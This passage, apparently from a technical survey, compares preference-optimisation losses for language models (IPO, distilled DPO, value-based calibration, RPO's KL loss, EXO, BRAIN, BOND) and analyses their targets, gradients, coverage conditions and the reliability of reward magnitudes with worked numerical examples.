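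where Ψ is any non-decreasing function. (They write τ for β.) If Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the solution is the same as for RLHF and DPO, because the log-odds of a win are then simply the reward gap. But log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to them, raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, and a certain win is worth infinity, which no finite β can offset. IPO therefore takes Ψ to be the identity, so that the reward for a response is its average win rate against μ. That lies between 0 and 1, and the gap between two responses at the optimum is

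Δ = [p(y_1 beats μ) − p(y_2 beats μ)] / β,

which can never exceed 1/β.

The dataset contains labels, not win rates. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that a single label can stand in for the difference in win rates, which changes the loss only by a constant as long as both responses come independently from μ. Each labelled pair then enters the regression in both orders. With the winner first, the label is 1 and the target for Δ is 1/β. With the loser first, the label is 0 and so is the target. Averaging the two squared errors gives

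½(Δ − 1/β)² + ½Δ² = (Δ − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²),

and this is where IPO's target of 1/(2β) comes from. Tang and colleagues write the same loss as (βΔ − 1)², with a target of 1/β, so their β is twice the original one. Anyone who copies a coefficient from one implementation to another should check which form it uses.

Every label has the same target, but if people label a pair repeatedly, the gap that minimises its average loss depends on how the labels split. If 73 of 100 people prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest at Δ = (0.73 − 0.27)/(2β), or 0.23/β. With one label per pair, which is the usual case, the loss pushes every gap toward 0.5/β. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that this pushes hard pairs too much and easy pairs too little. In terms of the implicit reward, the target gap is 0.5, which is five times too large for a pair whose true reward gap is 0.1 and six times too small for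 one whose true gap is 3.

IPO also shares two weaknesses with DPO. Its target is a change relative to the reference model, so if that model favours the loser by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability, a policy with zero loss still favours the loser, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss limits only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so both responses can become much less or much more likely without changing the loss.

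### Chained comparisons

A constant target runs into trouble when comparisons share responses. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C, that the reference model gives all three the same probability, and that T is IPO's target. IPO can fit both comparisons exactly, with a gap of T between neighbours and therefore 2T between A and C. Now add the comparison that this order implies, in which A beats C. IPO pulls that gap towards T too, which is incompatible with the other two. If a is the gap between neighbours, the loss is

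2(a − T)² + (2a − T)²,

with its minimum at a = 2T/3. The range from A to C shrinks from 2T to 4T/3. With T = 1, A's probability falls from 67% to 56%, although the only new evidence was in A's favour.

Fisch and colleagues prove the result for any number of responses. For n responses in a consistent order, the range is (n − 1)T if the data include only comparisons between neighbours and 2(n − 1)T/n if they include every pair. For ten responses, these ranges are 9T and 1.8T.

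They treat this as a defect of the loss, which seems only partly right, because 4T/3 is the value that IPO's own objective prescribes. If the better response always wins, A's win rate against a random draw from the three responses is 5/6, counting a draw of A itself as half a win, and C's is 1/6. Dividing the difference, 2/3, by β gives 2/(3β), which is 4T/3. The complete data therefore give the right value. The chain gives an inflated one because the derivation assumes that both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ, and a dataset of only neighbouring pairs breaks that assumption. The complaint still holds in practice, since real datasets contain whichever pairs somebody happened to collect, and the range that IPO fits depends on them.

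The targets conflict because no assignment of one fixed score to each response could produce them all. Fisch and colleagues note that IPO is the special case of a difference loss in which the winner's reward is 1 and the loser's is 0. In the chain, B would need a reward of 0 when compared with A and 1 when compared with C.

### The reward gap as the target

A reward model scores each response independently of the one it is compared with, so its reward differences are consistent across pairs. If responses A, B and C to the same prompt score 2, 1 and 0, the difference between A and C is 2, the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. A policy that fits those two pairs with zero loss therefore also fits the third. This does not hold for IPO, which sets the same target difference for every pair.

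The reward model's own training data may contain the chain, but there the extra comparison widens the gap between A and C, as it should. Fitting three Bradley-Terry scores with a penalty of 0.05 times each squared score gives a gap of 3.27 with the two neighbouring comparisons and 3.52 with all three. The fault can return if a developer caps the reward gaps to limit outliers. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a cap of 1, all three targets equal 1, as in IPO.

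The loss that Fisch and colleagues call distilled DPO is the average over pairs of

[βΔ − (r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))]².

Swapping the two responses flips the sign of both terms and leaves the square unchanged, so the loss can be computed without a label for which response won. If the reward model ranks a pair differently from the human label, the loss trains the policy to match the reward model. This corrects wrong labels if the reward model has generalised well, but a reward model that has generalised poorly will override correct ones.

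With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 and, for convenience, a factor of one half in front of the square, the loss on the pair is ½(Δ − 1)². Its derivative can be compared with those of DPO and IPO, where IPO has the same factor and a target of 0.5.

| Gap Δ | DPO | IPO | Difference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.269 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.007 | +4.5 | +4 |

At a gap of 5, DPO still pushes the gap up slightly, while the difference loss pulls it back with four times the force of its initial push. Under the difference loss, gradient descent with very small steps gives Δ = 1 − exp(−t), where t is again the step size multiplied by the number of steps. With DPO, the gap passes 1 at t ≈ 2.7 and keeps growing. With the difference loss, it has reached 0.93 by then, and training on this pair alone never takes it past 1. If training on other pairs that share the same weights pushes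 the gap past 1, the difference loss pulls it back with a force proportional to the overshoot.

The force also grows in proportion to errors in the target. If a pair's reward gap is wrongly set to 10 instead of 1, the initial force is ten times as strong, and it pushes the model towards the wrong gap even if the direction is right.

In practice the method has three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the comparisons, or choose an existing one. It can be much larger than the policy, because nobody needs it once training is over.
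2. Collect pairs of responses, score every response once, and save the scores along with the reference model's log-probabilities.
3. Minimise the squared loss over the saved pairs, as in any supervised training.

Fisch and colleagues suggest using the preference dataset twice, first with its labels to train the reward model and then without them to fit the policy. The reward differences are probably too large on pairs the reward model was trained on, so scoring fresh responses seems safer where the budget allows it. The extra time is moderate. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) reports 1.54 hours for distilled DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, against 0.92 hours for DPO.

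Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, independently arrived at nearly the same loss, which they called value-based calibration. They attribute the loss of information in earlier methods to the way Z(x) is eliminated. DPO puts the implicit reward into a reward-model loss, which removes the explicit reward along with Z(x), whereas subtracting two optimal log-ratios removes only Z(x). Their motivating example has three responses, two with almost the same reward and one with a much higher reward. A ranking loss separates the two similar responses as readily as it separates either from the best one.

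Mao and colleagues' version differs from distilled DPO in three ways. It divides each reward gap by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. It generates several responses per prompt with the reference model and compares every pair of them. It also combines the losses for a prompt as λ log Σ exp(loss/λ) instead of averaging them, which gives the worst-fitted pairs most of the weight. With their setting of λ = 0.2, a pair whose loss is 0.4 higher than another's counts 7.4 times as much. They want to stop easy pairs from slowing training, but if the worst-fitted pairs are often those with mistaken scores, this weighting will amplify the mistakes.

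Fisch and colleagues note that REBEL, a 2024 method by Gao and colleagues, regresses on the same reward differences online, collecting new responses during training. This changes which responses the loss covers, and the guarantee for the offline version depends almost entirely on coverage.

### What the exact minimiser achieves

Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues states that a policy that exactly minimises the distillation loss also maximises the KL-constrained objective, for any β above zero. It has four conditions:

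- The reference model gives every possible response some probability.
- The pairs cover every prompt and every combination of two responses.
- The reward is finite and always the same for a given response.
- The minimiser is the best of all possible policies, not only of those that a particular network can represent.

The reward-tilted policy has log-ratio gaps equal to the reward gaps divided by β, so its loss is zero on every pair. Any other minimiser must also have zero loss on every pair, and therefore the same odds between any two responses as the reward-tilted policy. The two distributions are then identical, because both sum to 1. The proof does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, so the rewards could also come from a program that checks answers.

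The coverage condition is stronger than the proof requires. If the gaps between A and B and between B and C are right, the gap between A and C is right too, so the pairs only need to link every response to every other through some chain. But every possible response must still appear in at least one pair, and a dataset with four responses to a prompt leaves out almost all of them.

When coverage fails, the loss fixes the proportions within each linked group of responses but leaves the group's total probability free. In the earlier toy prompt with data on A and B alone, the policy that gives C 90% of the probability has zero loss here as well. Using separate pairs for the same prompt discards even more information. If one pair has scores of 5 and 4 and another has scores of 1 and 0, both have a target of 1/β, so the loss ignores the fact that both responses in the first pair scored higher than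 both in the second. A developer can correct this without new labels by also pairing responses across the two pairs, as Mao and colleagues do with their candidates. Responses outside the dataset remain unconstrained. This should be less of a problem for an online method such as REBEL, because a response like C would soon appear among the policy's own samples and receive its low score.

A finite target for the gap does not by itself keep the winner's probability from falling. In the earlier word-by-word policy, where "the cat sat" beats "the dog sat", the winner's probability starts at 0.016. If the reward gap is 1 and β = 1, training stops at a gap of 1, and the winner's probability rises to 0.021. With β = 0.1 the target gap is 10, and by the time training reaches it the winner's probability has fallen to 0.00004, about 1/360 of its starting value. Mao and colleagues set β to 0.05, so a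 reward difference of one standard deviation gives a target log-ratio gap of 20. Over responses of 200 tokens, that is only a tenth of a nat per token, and a language model has far more ways to achieve it than a bag of words. Still, the small example shows that a difference loss with a small β can displace probability much as DPO does.

The condition on the policy matters too. When the policy is limited, the mix of pairs determines which gaps it fits, the same problem Gopalan and colleagues found in DPO. In their example with responses P, Q and R, knowing the true rewards exactly hardly helps. With β = 1 and only the pair (P, R), fitting the squared loss to those rewards gives the same bad policy as DPO. With all three pairs, the squared loss moves the policy in the wrong direction when (P, R) is more than 4 times as common as each of the others, a threshold only slightly higher than DPO's.

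### How far the magnitudes can be trusted

A reward model's scores can change without affecting a ranking loss, as long as their order stays the same, but the same change can greatly alter the target of a difference loss. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can correct for it by tuning β. Tuning β can't fully correct for an uneven change. For example, if the scores of the toy prompt change from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 1 and 0, the order stays the same, but with β = 1 the target probability of A rises from 0.78 to 0.96.

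Bradley-Terry training gives the size of a reward gap a meaning, since a gap of 1 should correspond to winning 73% of the time. But it enforces that meaning only weakly, because with one label per pair, a reward model that could fit every label would have infinite gaps, as in DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice reward models underfit such data and that developers regularise them on purpose. The paper considers this an important reason why RLHF stays closer to the reference model than DPO. Underfitting helps stability, but it also makes the scale of the scores depend partly on when training stopped and how strong the regularisation was.

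Large reward gaps are the least reliable. A gap of 5 implies about 67 upsets in 10,000 comparisons and a gap of 8 implies about 3, so it would take thousands of labels to tell them apart. The squared loss nevertheless penalises a misfit between 5 and 8 as much as one between 0 and 3, where the win probability changes from 50% to 95%. This is one argument for comparing probabilities with a KL divergence instead.

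Reward models are usually tested on how often they rank held-out pairs correctly, but this depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the gaps between them are the right size. A more useful check groups held-out pairs by predicted gap and compares how often the higher-scored response wins in each group with σ(gap). If it wins 73% of the time instead of 88% in pairs with a predicted gap of about 2, the gaps in that range are twice as large as they should be. The check works on ordinary preference data with one label per pair, because each group's win rate averages over many pairs.

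Mao and colleagues divide reward differences by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, because the spread of rewards differs from prompt to prompt. In the KL-constrained objective, this amounts to multiplying β by that standard deviation. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for one prompt and 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for another then both give gaps of 1.22 between neighbours. This is sensible if the difference in spread is an artefact of the reward model. But if the second prompt really has three almost equally good answers, the policy gets the same strong push as for the first, quite possibly on the basis of noise. With only two responses per prompt, the standard deviation is half the gap, so the normalised gap is always 2. Value-based calibration then turns into IPO, except that the reward model picks the winner. The method needs at least three responses per prompt, and preferably more, for the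 sizes of the reward gaps to have any effect.

### Regression on single responses

All these methods subtract one response from another in order to remove Z(x). If Z(x) were known, the policy could fit each response separately, with the loss

[β × log-ratio − r(x, y) + β log Z(x)]².

Fitting absolute log-ratios would also close part of the gap in coverage. In the toy prompt with β = 1, a policy that meets the targets for A and B gives them probabilities of 0.784 and 0.173, which leaves the correct 0.042 for C. The policy that moved probability to C is therefore no longer a solution. More generally, the fit determines the total probability of the responses in the dataset, and so the total left for all other responses, but not how the policy divides that remainder among them.

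The obstacle is that Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. For a small β, a few rare high-scoring responses can dominate that average, and a modest sample will miss them. Quantile reward policy optimisation, a method from 2025, avoids the estimate by transforming the reward. It replaces the score of a response with its quantile q, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, whatever the distribution of the original scores. The average therefore has an exact value,

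Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β (exp(1/β) − 1),

which is the same for all prompts.

With β = 0.1, log Z is 7.70, and the target for the log-ratio is 10q − 7.70. A response at the top of the distribution becomes about 10 times as likely as before, one at the median becomes about 15 times less likely, and one at quantile 0.77 stays about as likely. For small β, no response can become more than about 1/β times as likely. This makes β easier to interpret than in the pairwise losses, where the effect of a given value depends on the scale of the scores.

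To estimate the quantile q, one samples several responses per prompt from the reference model and scores them. One can still do this before training begins. With 20 samples, one more or one fewer response falling below the given score changes q by 0.05. At β = 0.1, this changes the target by half a nat.

Quantiles also remove the dependence on reward magnitudes, since they use only the order of the scores. But they spread a prompt's answers from 0 to 1 whether the answers are nearly identical or vary widely in quality. The quantile objective is close to IPO's. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO's reward as a response's expected probability of beating a response from the reference model. If the higher-scoring response always wins, that probability is the quantile, and the two methods have the same optimal policy. IPO fits this policy from labelled pairs, while the quantile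 method uses scores for single responses.

### When a separate reward model pays

A reward model trained on the same comparisons as the policy cannot contain information that the comparisons lack. Any advantage over the policy must come from how it generalises, or from resources the policy lacks, such as a larger network or additional data. To isolate the effect of generalisation, Zhang and colleagues relabelled a dialogue dataset with a reward model that served as the ground truth. They then trained a separate reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting network, with the same data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The separate reward model's preference probabilities were closer to the true ones than the policy's implied probabilities, and it was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 generated responses.

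Their formula for the policy's probabilities in this comparison leaves out β. If the calculation also left it out, the policy would look far more certain than its training loss implies, and the result on probabilities would mean little. The result on picking responses is not affected, because it depends only on order.

Their explanation is that the reward model is simpler than the policy. It adds a single linear layer with one output to the shared network, whereas the policy's implicit reward sums log-ratios over every token, each from a layer that covers the whole vocabulary. When they flipped labels at random, the policy memorised them completely and the reward model stayed at the level of guessing. This is consistent with underfitted reward models having finite gaps, but the identical training settings may partly explain it, since a large network with one output can usually memorise labels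 too if it trains for long enough. In their tests, the gain of distilled DPO over DPO was mostly small.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, quantify the dependence on simplicity. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences, a reward that is linear in d_R features, a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features up to normalisation, and exact optimisation. With n comparisons, the shortfall in true reward has a statistical part of order √(d_R/n) for two-stage RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. For both methods, the shortfall also includes a term that grows with β, because β keeps the policy near the reference model.

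Suppose d_R = 100, d_P = 1,000 and β = 0.1. Ignoring constants, the shortfall with 10,000 comparisons is 0.1 for RLHF and 1 for DPO. With a million comparisons, both are 0.01. But β can be chosen, and setting it in proportion to √(d_P/n) makes DPO's shortfall of order √(d_P/n). Which method does better then depends on whether d_R or d_P is smaller. A separate reward model helps if judging responses is simpler than producing them, and it helps most when data are scarce.

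The bounds apply to reinforcement learning that optimises the learned reward exactly, so a policy that fits reward gaps on a fixed set of pairs has the coverage error in addition. It is also unclear what the number of features would be for a language model. Zhang and colleagues derive a similar bound, in which the error grows with the size of the model class, but they say it shows how the error scales and is not a sharp guarantee.

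The balance changes if the reward model cannot represent what people prefer. In that case, Nika and colleagues find that RLHF has a constant extra error, which more comparisons do not remove, while adjusting β can still reduce DPO's error. Gopalan and colleagues find that DPO fails under misspecification, but their example is a different case, in which the reward model is accurate and the policy is too limited to match it. A policy distilled from a reward model can have both kinds of error. It inherits the reward model's errors, and if it cannot fit all the reward gaps, the result also depends on which pairs are most common.

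## Fitting a reward model's preferences with a KL divergence

Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) fits the same reward gaps as distilled DPO but compares them as win probabilities, so errors in large gaps add little to the loss. NVIDIA introduced the method while training its Nemotron-4 340B language model. Sun and colleagues later turned it into a framework that covers most of the losses discussed so far.

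### The loss on one pair

The loss on a pair is the preference KL described earlier, from the reward model's win probability, p = σ(η × reward gap), to the policy's, q = σ(βΔ):

KL(p || q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The loss is zero when q = p, that is, when βΔ equals η times the reward gap. Only log q and log(1 − q) depend on the policy. Their derivatives with respect to βΔ are 1 − q and −q, so the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −βp(1 − q) + β(1 − p)q, which simplifies to β(q − p).

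The derivatives below are for a reward gap of 1 and β = η = 1, which give a target probability of 0.731. The squared loss again has a factor of one half.

| Gap Δ | DPO | Squared loss | KL loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.231 |
| 1 | −0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.007 | +4 | +0.262 |

The KL loss has the same finite optimum as the squared loss, but its gradient cannot exceed β in magnitude. For this pair, the gradient always lies between −0.731 and +0.269.

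Close to the optimum, the KL loss is approximately ½ p(1 − p)(βΔ − η × reward gap)², a squared loss weighted by p(1 − p). The weight is 0.25 when η × reward gap is 0, 0.197 when it is 1, and 0.007 when it is 5. The full KL loss is 0.50 when βΔ is 0 and its target, η × reward gap, is 3, but only 0.005 when βΔ is 5 and the target is 8. The unweighted squared loss, ½(βΔ − η × reward gap)², is 4.5 in both cases.

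The KL loss gives large gaps little weight, so they are slow to fit. If a single pair's gap can move freely, gradient descent on the squared loss covers 93% of the distance to any target by t ≈ 2.7, in the same units of time as before. The KL loss takes until t ≈ 13 for a target of 1, 187 for a target of 5, and about 2,500 for a target of 8. On pairs with large reward gaps, training will often end before the policy gets near the target, so the KL loss acts much like DPO there.

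The bounded gradient also limits the harm from an outlying score. If a pair has a reward gap of 10 instead of 1, the squared loss's initial derivative is ten times too large, while the KL loss's changes only from −0.231 to −0.5, so the mistake has much less effect on weights that other pairs share. But the target is still wrong, and when the policy reaches the correct gap of 1, the derivative is −0.269, the same as in DPO to three decimal places, so the gap keeps growing. A mistaken sign does more damage, since a reward gap of −10 gives a derivative of 0.731 at the correct gap of 1, which pushes the policy away from it in the wrong direction.

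### DPO and label smoothing as special cases

As the reward gap goes to infinity, p goes to 1, so the second term of the loss vanishes and the first becomes −log q = −log σ(βΔ), which is the DPO loss. DPO is therefore equivalent to distilling a reward model that assigns probability 1 to the preferred response in every pair.

If every reward gap, after scaling by η, equals log((1 − ε)/ε), then p = 1 − ε and the loss is the label-smoothed DPO loss given earlier minus the entropy of p, which does not depend on the policy. The same algebra applies when the gap varies, so RPO is equivalent to label smoothing with a separate ε for each pair. A scaled reward gap of 1 corresponds to an error rate ε of 27%, a gap of 5 to 0.7%, and a gap of 0 to 50%. When the gap is 0, the loss is lowest when the policy's odds for that pair match the reference model's.

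In this framework, replacing the KL divergence with a squared distance gives distilled DPO, or IPO if the reward gap is always ½. Sun and colleagues also include SimPO, which has no reference model and divides a response's log-probability by its length. They obtain it by making the reference log-probability proportional to length. This looks like a loose analogy, because such a reference subtracts a fixed amount per token instead of dividing by the number of tokens.

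The coefficients β and η work differently here than in the squared loss, where raising η has the same effect as lowering β. Multiplying both by the same number leaves the optimal gap unchanged but changes the shape of the KL loss. With β = η = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, both probabilities are near one half, and the loss is almost exactly (βΔ − 0.1)²/8, a squared loss. With β = η = 10 and the same reward gap, the target probability is 0.99995, and the gradient is nearly the same as DPO's until Δ is close to 1.

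Sun and colleagues call the loss a "backward" KL, although the target distribution is the first argument. Their appendix also gives a "forward" version with the same formula, presumably by mistake. The formula to use is KL(reward model's probabilities || policy's probabilities). Swapping the arguments gives a loss with quite different gradients.

### Several responses at once

With K responses to a prompt, the softmax function replaces the sigmoid. The two distributions over the K responses are

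p_k = exp(η r_k) / Σ_j exp(η r_j) and q_k = exp(β ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(β ℓ_j),

where r_k is the reward of response k and ℓ_k its log-ratio. Adding a constant to every exponent changes neither distribution, so log Z(x) cancels as it does for a pair. The gradient of KL(p || q) is

β Σ_k (q_k − p_k) ∇ log π_θ(y_k|x).

With one copy each of the toy responses A, B and C, rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β = η = 1, q is one third for each response at the start of training, while p is 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Gradient descent therefore raises the log-probability of A with weight 0.332 and lowers those of B and C with weights 0.089 and 0.243. The signed weights always sum to zero.

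Extending the squared loss takes an extra step, because squaring each response's own error would leave log Z(x) in place. Let d_k = βℓ_k − ηr_k be the error for response k. Sun and colleagues subtract from each d_k the average error of the other K − 1 responses, which removes the constant, and then sum half the squares. If d̂_k is the error after this subtraction, the gradient is

β K/(K − 1) × Σ_k d̂_k ∇ log π_θ(y_k|x).

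When the policy has just generated the K responses and η = 1, descending the squared loss moves the weights in the same direction as RLOO, the leave-one-out version of REINFORCE. REINFORCE is a reinforcement learning method that samples responses, scores them, and changes their log-probabilities in proportion to their scores. RLOO first subtracts the average score of the other samples from each score to reduce noise. The directions match because the RLHF score of a response, its reward minus the KL penalty term βℓ_k, is exactly −d_k. The offline squared loss applies the same update to responses that some other model generated earlier.

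The KL loss can also use fresh samples. It has the same optimum as the squared loss if the policy can represent that optimum, but it replaces d̂_k with q_k − p_k, which always lies between −1 and 1. This prevents a single extreme score from dominating an update, which may explain why several of the paper's online runs crashed with the squared loss and none did with the KL loss.

f-RPO, from *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026), has a similar name but uses KL for a different purpose. It estimates the divergence between the distributions of higher-ranked and lower-ranked responses, using only their order in ranked lists. The data fix both distributions, and the method uses the policy's implicit reward to distinguish them, so a lower loss means a larger estimated divergence. For a single pair, the reverse-KL loss is exp(−implicit reward of the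 winner) plus the implicit reward of the loser. The loser's term has no lower bound, so if a response appears only once, as a loser, nothing in the loss stops its probability from falling to zero.

### KL to the reward-tilted policy

With enough responses per prompt, these losses approach a divergence between the policy and the reward-tilted policy π* over all possible text. The RLHF objective equals −β KL(π_θ || π*) plus a constant, as derived earlier. On the toy prompt with β = 1, the objective is 1.30 for the reference model and −0.97 for the policy that mostly answers C. This policy's KL divergence from π* is 2.27 nats larger than the reference model's, which matches the difference in their objectives.

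KL(π_θ || π*) is an average over the policy's own responses, so minimising it normally requires reinforcement learning. EXO, the method of Ji and colleagues, avoids this by rewriting the divergence as an average over the reference model's responses, each weighted by π_θ/π_ref. This average still contains Z(x), so they normalise over the K sampled responses and minimise KL(q || p), with q and p as defined above. The formula for p does not need the reference probabilities because responses common under the reference model already appear more often in the sample.

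They use two coefficients, β_π for the log-ratios and β_r for the rewards, which correspond to β and 1/η here. The product of the two determines the optimum. Their result that the gradient becomes the RLHF gradient as K grows applies to the policy itself only when β_π = 1. For other values, it applies to a blend of the policy and the reference model, proportional to π_θ^β_π × π_ref^(1−β_π). But with β_π = 1, each group of samples may provide little information about how the responses below the top one compare. If the KL coefficient is 0.1, for example, β_r must also be 0.1, and for rewards of 2, 1 and 0 the target gives the top response a probability of 99.995%.

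The number of samples is a bigger limitation. A response with a log-ratio of 10 is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Four or eight reference samples will rarely include such a response, even if the policy now produces little else. In a test on generating positive film reviews, Ji and colleagues found that the trade-off between reward and KL began to settle as the number of samples, K, increased within this range. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that so few samples are enough once the policy has moved far from the reference model.

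Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIn*, estimate the opposite direction, KL(π* || π_θ). Minimising it is the same as ordinary supervised training on responses drawn from π*, which nobody can sample directly. BRAIn therefore works as follows:

1. Draw n responses from a proposal model, which is the reference model at first.
2. Weight each response by exp(r/β) × π_ref/proposal, and divide the weights by their sum.
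3. Subtract from each weight a second one, proportional to π_θ/proposal and normalised in the same way.
4. Use the differences as weights on the gradients of the log-probabilities.
5. Every so often, replace the proposal with the current policy and draw again.

Without step 3, every weight is positive, so training raises the probability of even the worst response in the sample. In the toy case, C would have a weight of +0.090. Subtracting C's current share of one third gives −0.243, the same value as in the softmax example above. This subtraction is valid because the average of ∇ log π_θ over the policy's own responses is zero. Normalising the weights usually biases such an estimate, but Pandey and colleagues prove that this is the gradient of a well-defined divergence between the two sets of weights, and that the divergence has its only minimum at π_θ = π*.

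On a dataset of Reddit posts, the reward model used in training scored BRAIn's summaries above the reference summaries 95.2% of the time. This fell to 61.1% without the subtraction and to 61.4% with the subtraction but without normalising its weights, so almost all the benefit depends on the normalisation.

They also turned DPO into BRAIn one change at a time on a dialogue dataset, with another language model as the judge. DPO on pairs labelled by the reward model won about 67% of comparisons with the dataset's answers. Replacing the hard labels with the reward model's probabilities raised this to 69.3%, and comparing 32 responses together instead of in 16 pairs raised it to 73.9%. Refreshing the proposal raised it to 74.4%. Each figure has a margin of about 1.3 points, so the gain from comparing many responses is clear, the gain from soft labels is less certain, and the last change may have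 had no effect.

The experiments depart from the theory by averaging the log-probabilities of a response's tokens instead of adding them. If the averages also enter the weights, averaging in effect multiplies the log-ratio of a 50-token response by 0.02. This factor varies with length, so the minimum is no longer exactly π*.

### Spreading or concentrating

The direction of the KL matters when the policy cannot represent the reward-tilted policy π*. The earlier one-parameter policy gives responses P, Q and R probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. If P and Q each have a reward of 5, R has a reward of 0, β = 1 and the reference model is uniform, then π* gives P and Q 49.8% each and R 0.3%. But the one-parameter policy can raise P's probability only by lowering Q's.

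| Minimised divergence | P | Q | R | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π* \|\| π_θ) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.33 |
| KL(π_θ \|\| π*) | 99.2% | below 0.1% | 0.8% | 4.96 |

Minimising KL(π* || π_θ) forces the policy to cover both good responses, which it can do only by keeping the bad one too. If the policy comes first, as in KL(π_θ || π*), it concentrates on one good response and drops the other. (Q would serve equally well, with θ negative.) Ji and colleagues prefer this second behaviour because users see only what the policy generates, and diversity is worth having only among good responses. Their argument is strong for a task with one right answer. For open-ended prompts, losing Q is a real drawback, although KL(π_θ || π*) includes an entropy term that discourages complete collapse.

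They compared the two directions on Reddit summaries, using the same reward model and coefficients. GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's preferred one 64% of the time with the policy first in the KL divergence, and 41% with the target first. The difference is large, but the two losses have gradients of different sizes, so the same coefficients may not suit both. They also found that the target-first loss did worse with eight responses than with four in the film-review test, which they attribute to spreading. In contrast, the target-first loss of Pandey and colleagues improved considerably on dialogue when they compared 32 responses at once.

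Ji and colleagues describe DPO itself as minimising KL(π* || π_θ), but their proof is for a version with soft labels and infinitely many responses per prompt. Ordinary DPO, with one hard label per pair, has the infinite gaps described earlier, so it can fail without spreading probability too widely.

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) compared the two KL directions using a target they could sample. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The kept response follows a reward-tilted policy with β = 1/(N − 1), where the reward is roughly the logarithm of the response's quantile. With N = 8 and no ties, the top response becomes 8 times as likely as before, and a median response becomes one-sixteenth as likely. They trained a news summarisation model online to match this distribution. The target-first loss lagged behind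 the policy-first loss on reward. An equal mixture of the two reached about the same reward as the policy-first loss and came closer to the target on both divergences than either direction alone. Poor importance weights cannot explain the target-first loss's lag, because its samples come from the target itself. This makes the result better evidence for the effect of direction.

For a single pair, the policy can usually match the target, so the direction of the KL divergence mainly affects the path of training. With β = 1, the derivative of KL(q || p) with respect to Δ is q(1 − q)(Δ − η × reward gap).

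| Scaled reward gap | Δ | Target first, KL(p \|\| q) | Policy first, KL(q \|\| p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −0.724 | −0.040 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.231 | −0.250 |
| 1 | 5 | +0.262 | +0.027 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.500 | −2.500 |

When the policy comes first in the KL divergence, a confident policy barely changes during training, whether it is right or wrong. The gradient also grows in proportion to an outlying score, so only the target-first direction protects against outliers. An infinite reward gap makes the policy-first loss infinite, so EXO needs smoothed labels from the start when it has only labelled pairs.

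### Does squared error lack a justification?

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) makes a statistical case for the KL loss over the squared one. It assumes that an ideal language model exists and that people prefer responses according to its probabilities:

p(y_1 beats y_2) = π_ideal(y_1)^κ / [π_ideal(y_1)^κ + π_ideal(y_2)^κ],

with κ usually between 0 and 1. (The paper writes γ.) A reward model trained on comparisons is then a simulator of preferences. One could draw artificial labels from it and fit the policy to them by maximum likelihood, but averaging over all possible draws gives the same objective without the noise. This average is the KL between the two win probabilities, plus a constant. By contrast, the paper finds no statistical reason to choose squared error over, say, absolute error.

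The argument is sound for preference labels, since each one is a random win or loss. It is weaker for distillation, where the reward model gives an exact reward difference and the policy only has to match it. The choice of loss then matters only if the policy cannot match every difference or does not train long enough. In those cases, the best loss depends on where the reward model's errors are.

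If each reward gap were estimated only from n labels of its own pair, the variance of the estimate would be about 1/(n p(1 − p)). With 100 labels, the standard error would be 0.2 for a gap of 0 and 1.2 for a gap of 5. The standard statistical approach is to weight each squared error by the inverse of its variance. These weights are proportional to p(1 − p), as are those the KL loss applies near its optimum, which is a good reason to prefer the KL loss when large gaps are the least reliable. If the errors were about equally large at every gap, ordinary squared error would be the natural choice. A reward model generalises across many pairs, so its errors need not follow either pattern.

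The paper's convergence theorem applies equally to a squared loss on the same gaps. The theorem assumes that the available policies include the exact distribution that the reward model implies, so both losses reach zero on the training pairs at exactly the same policies. The constant in the guarantee is also very large, because the proof includes a factor of e^(4B), where B is the largest size a centred reward can have. For B = 5, this factor is almost 500 million.

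Squared error also has a justification that the paper does not mention. On fresh samples it gives the RLHF gradient, as the comparison with RLOO shows, and neither absolute error nor the KL loss does. This is no defence by the standards of *Beyond RLHF*, which rejects the RLHF objective as the goal. Its ideal model has probabilities proportional to exp(r/κ), with no reference model. Taken literally, this is an odd target for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about e^1082 possible 100-token strings, and nearly all of them are gibberish. At κ = 0.5, a single good response would need a reward about 541 higher than theirs to be as likely as all of them together. In practice the method adds a KL penalty that brings the reference model back, but the theorem leaves this penalty out.

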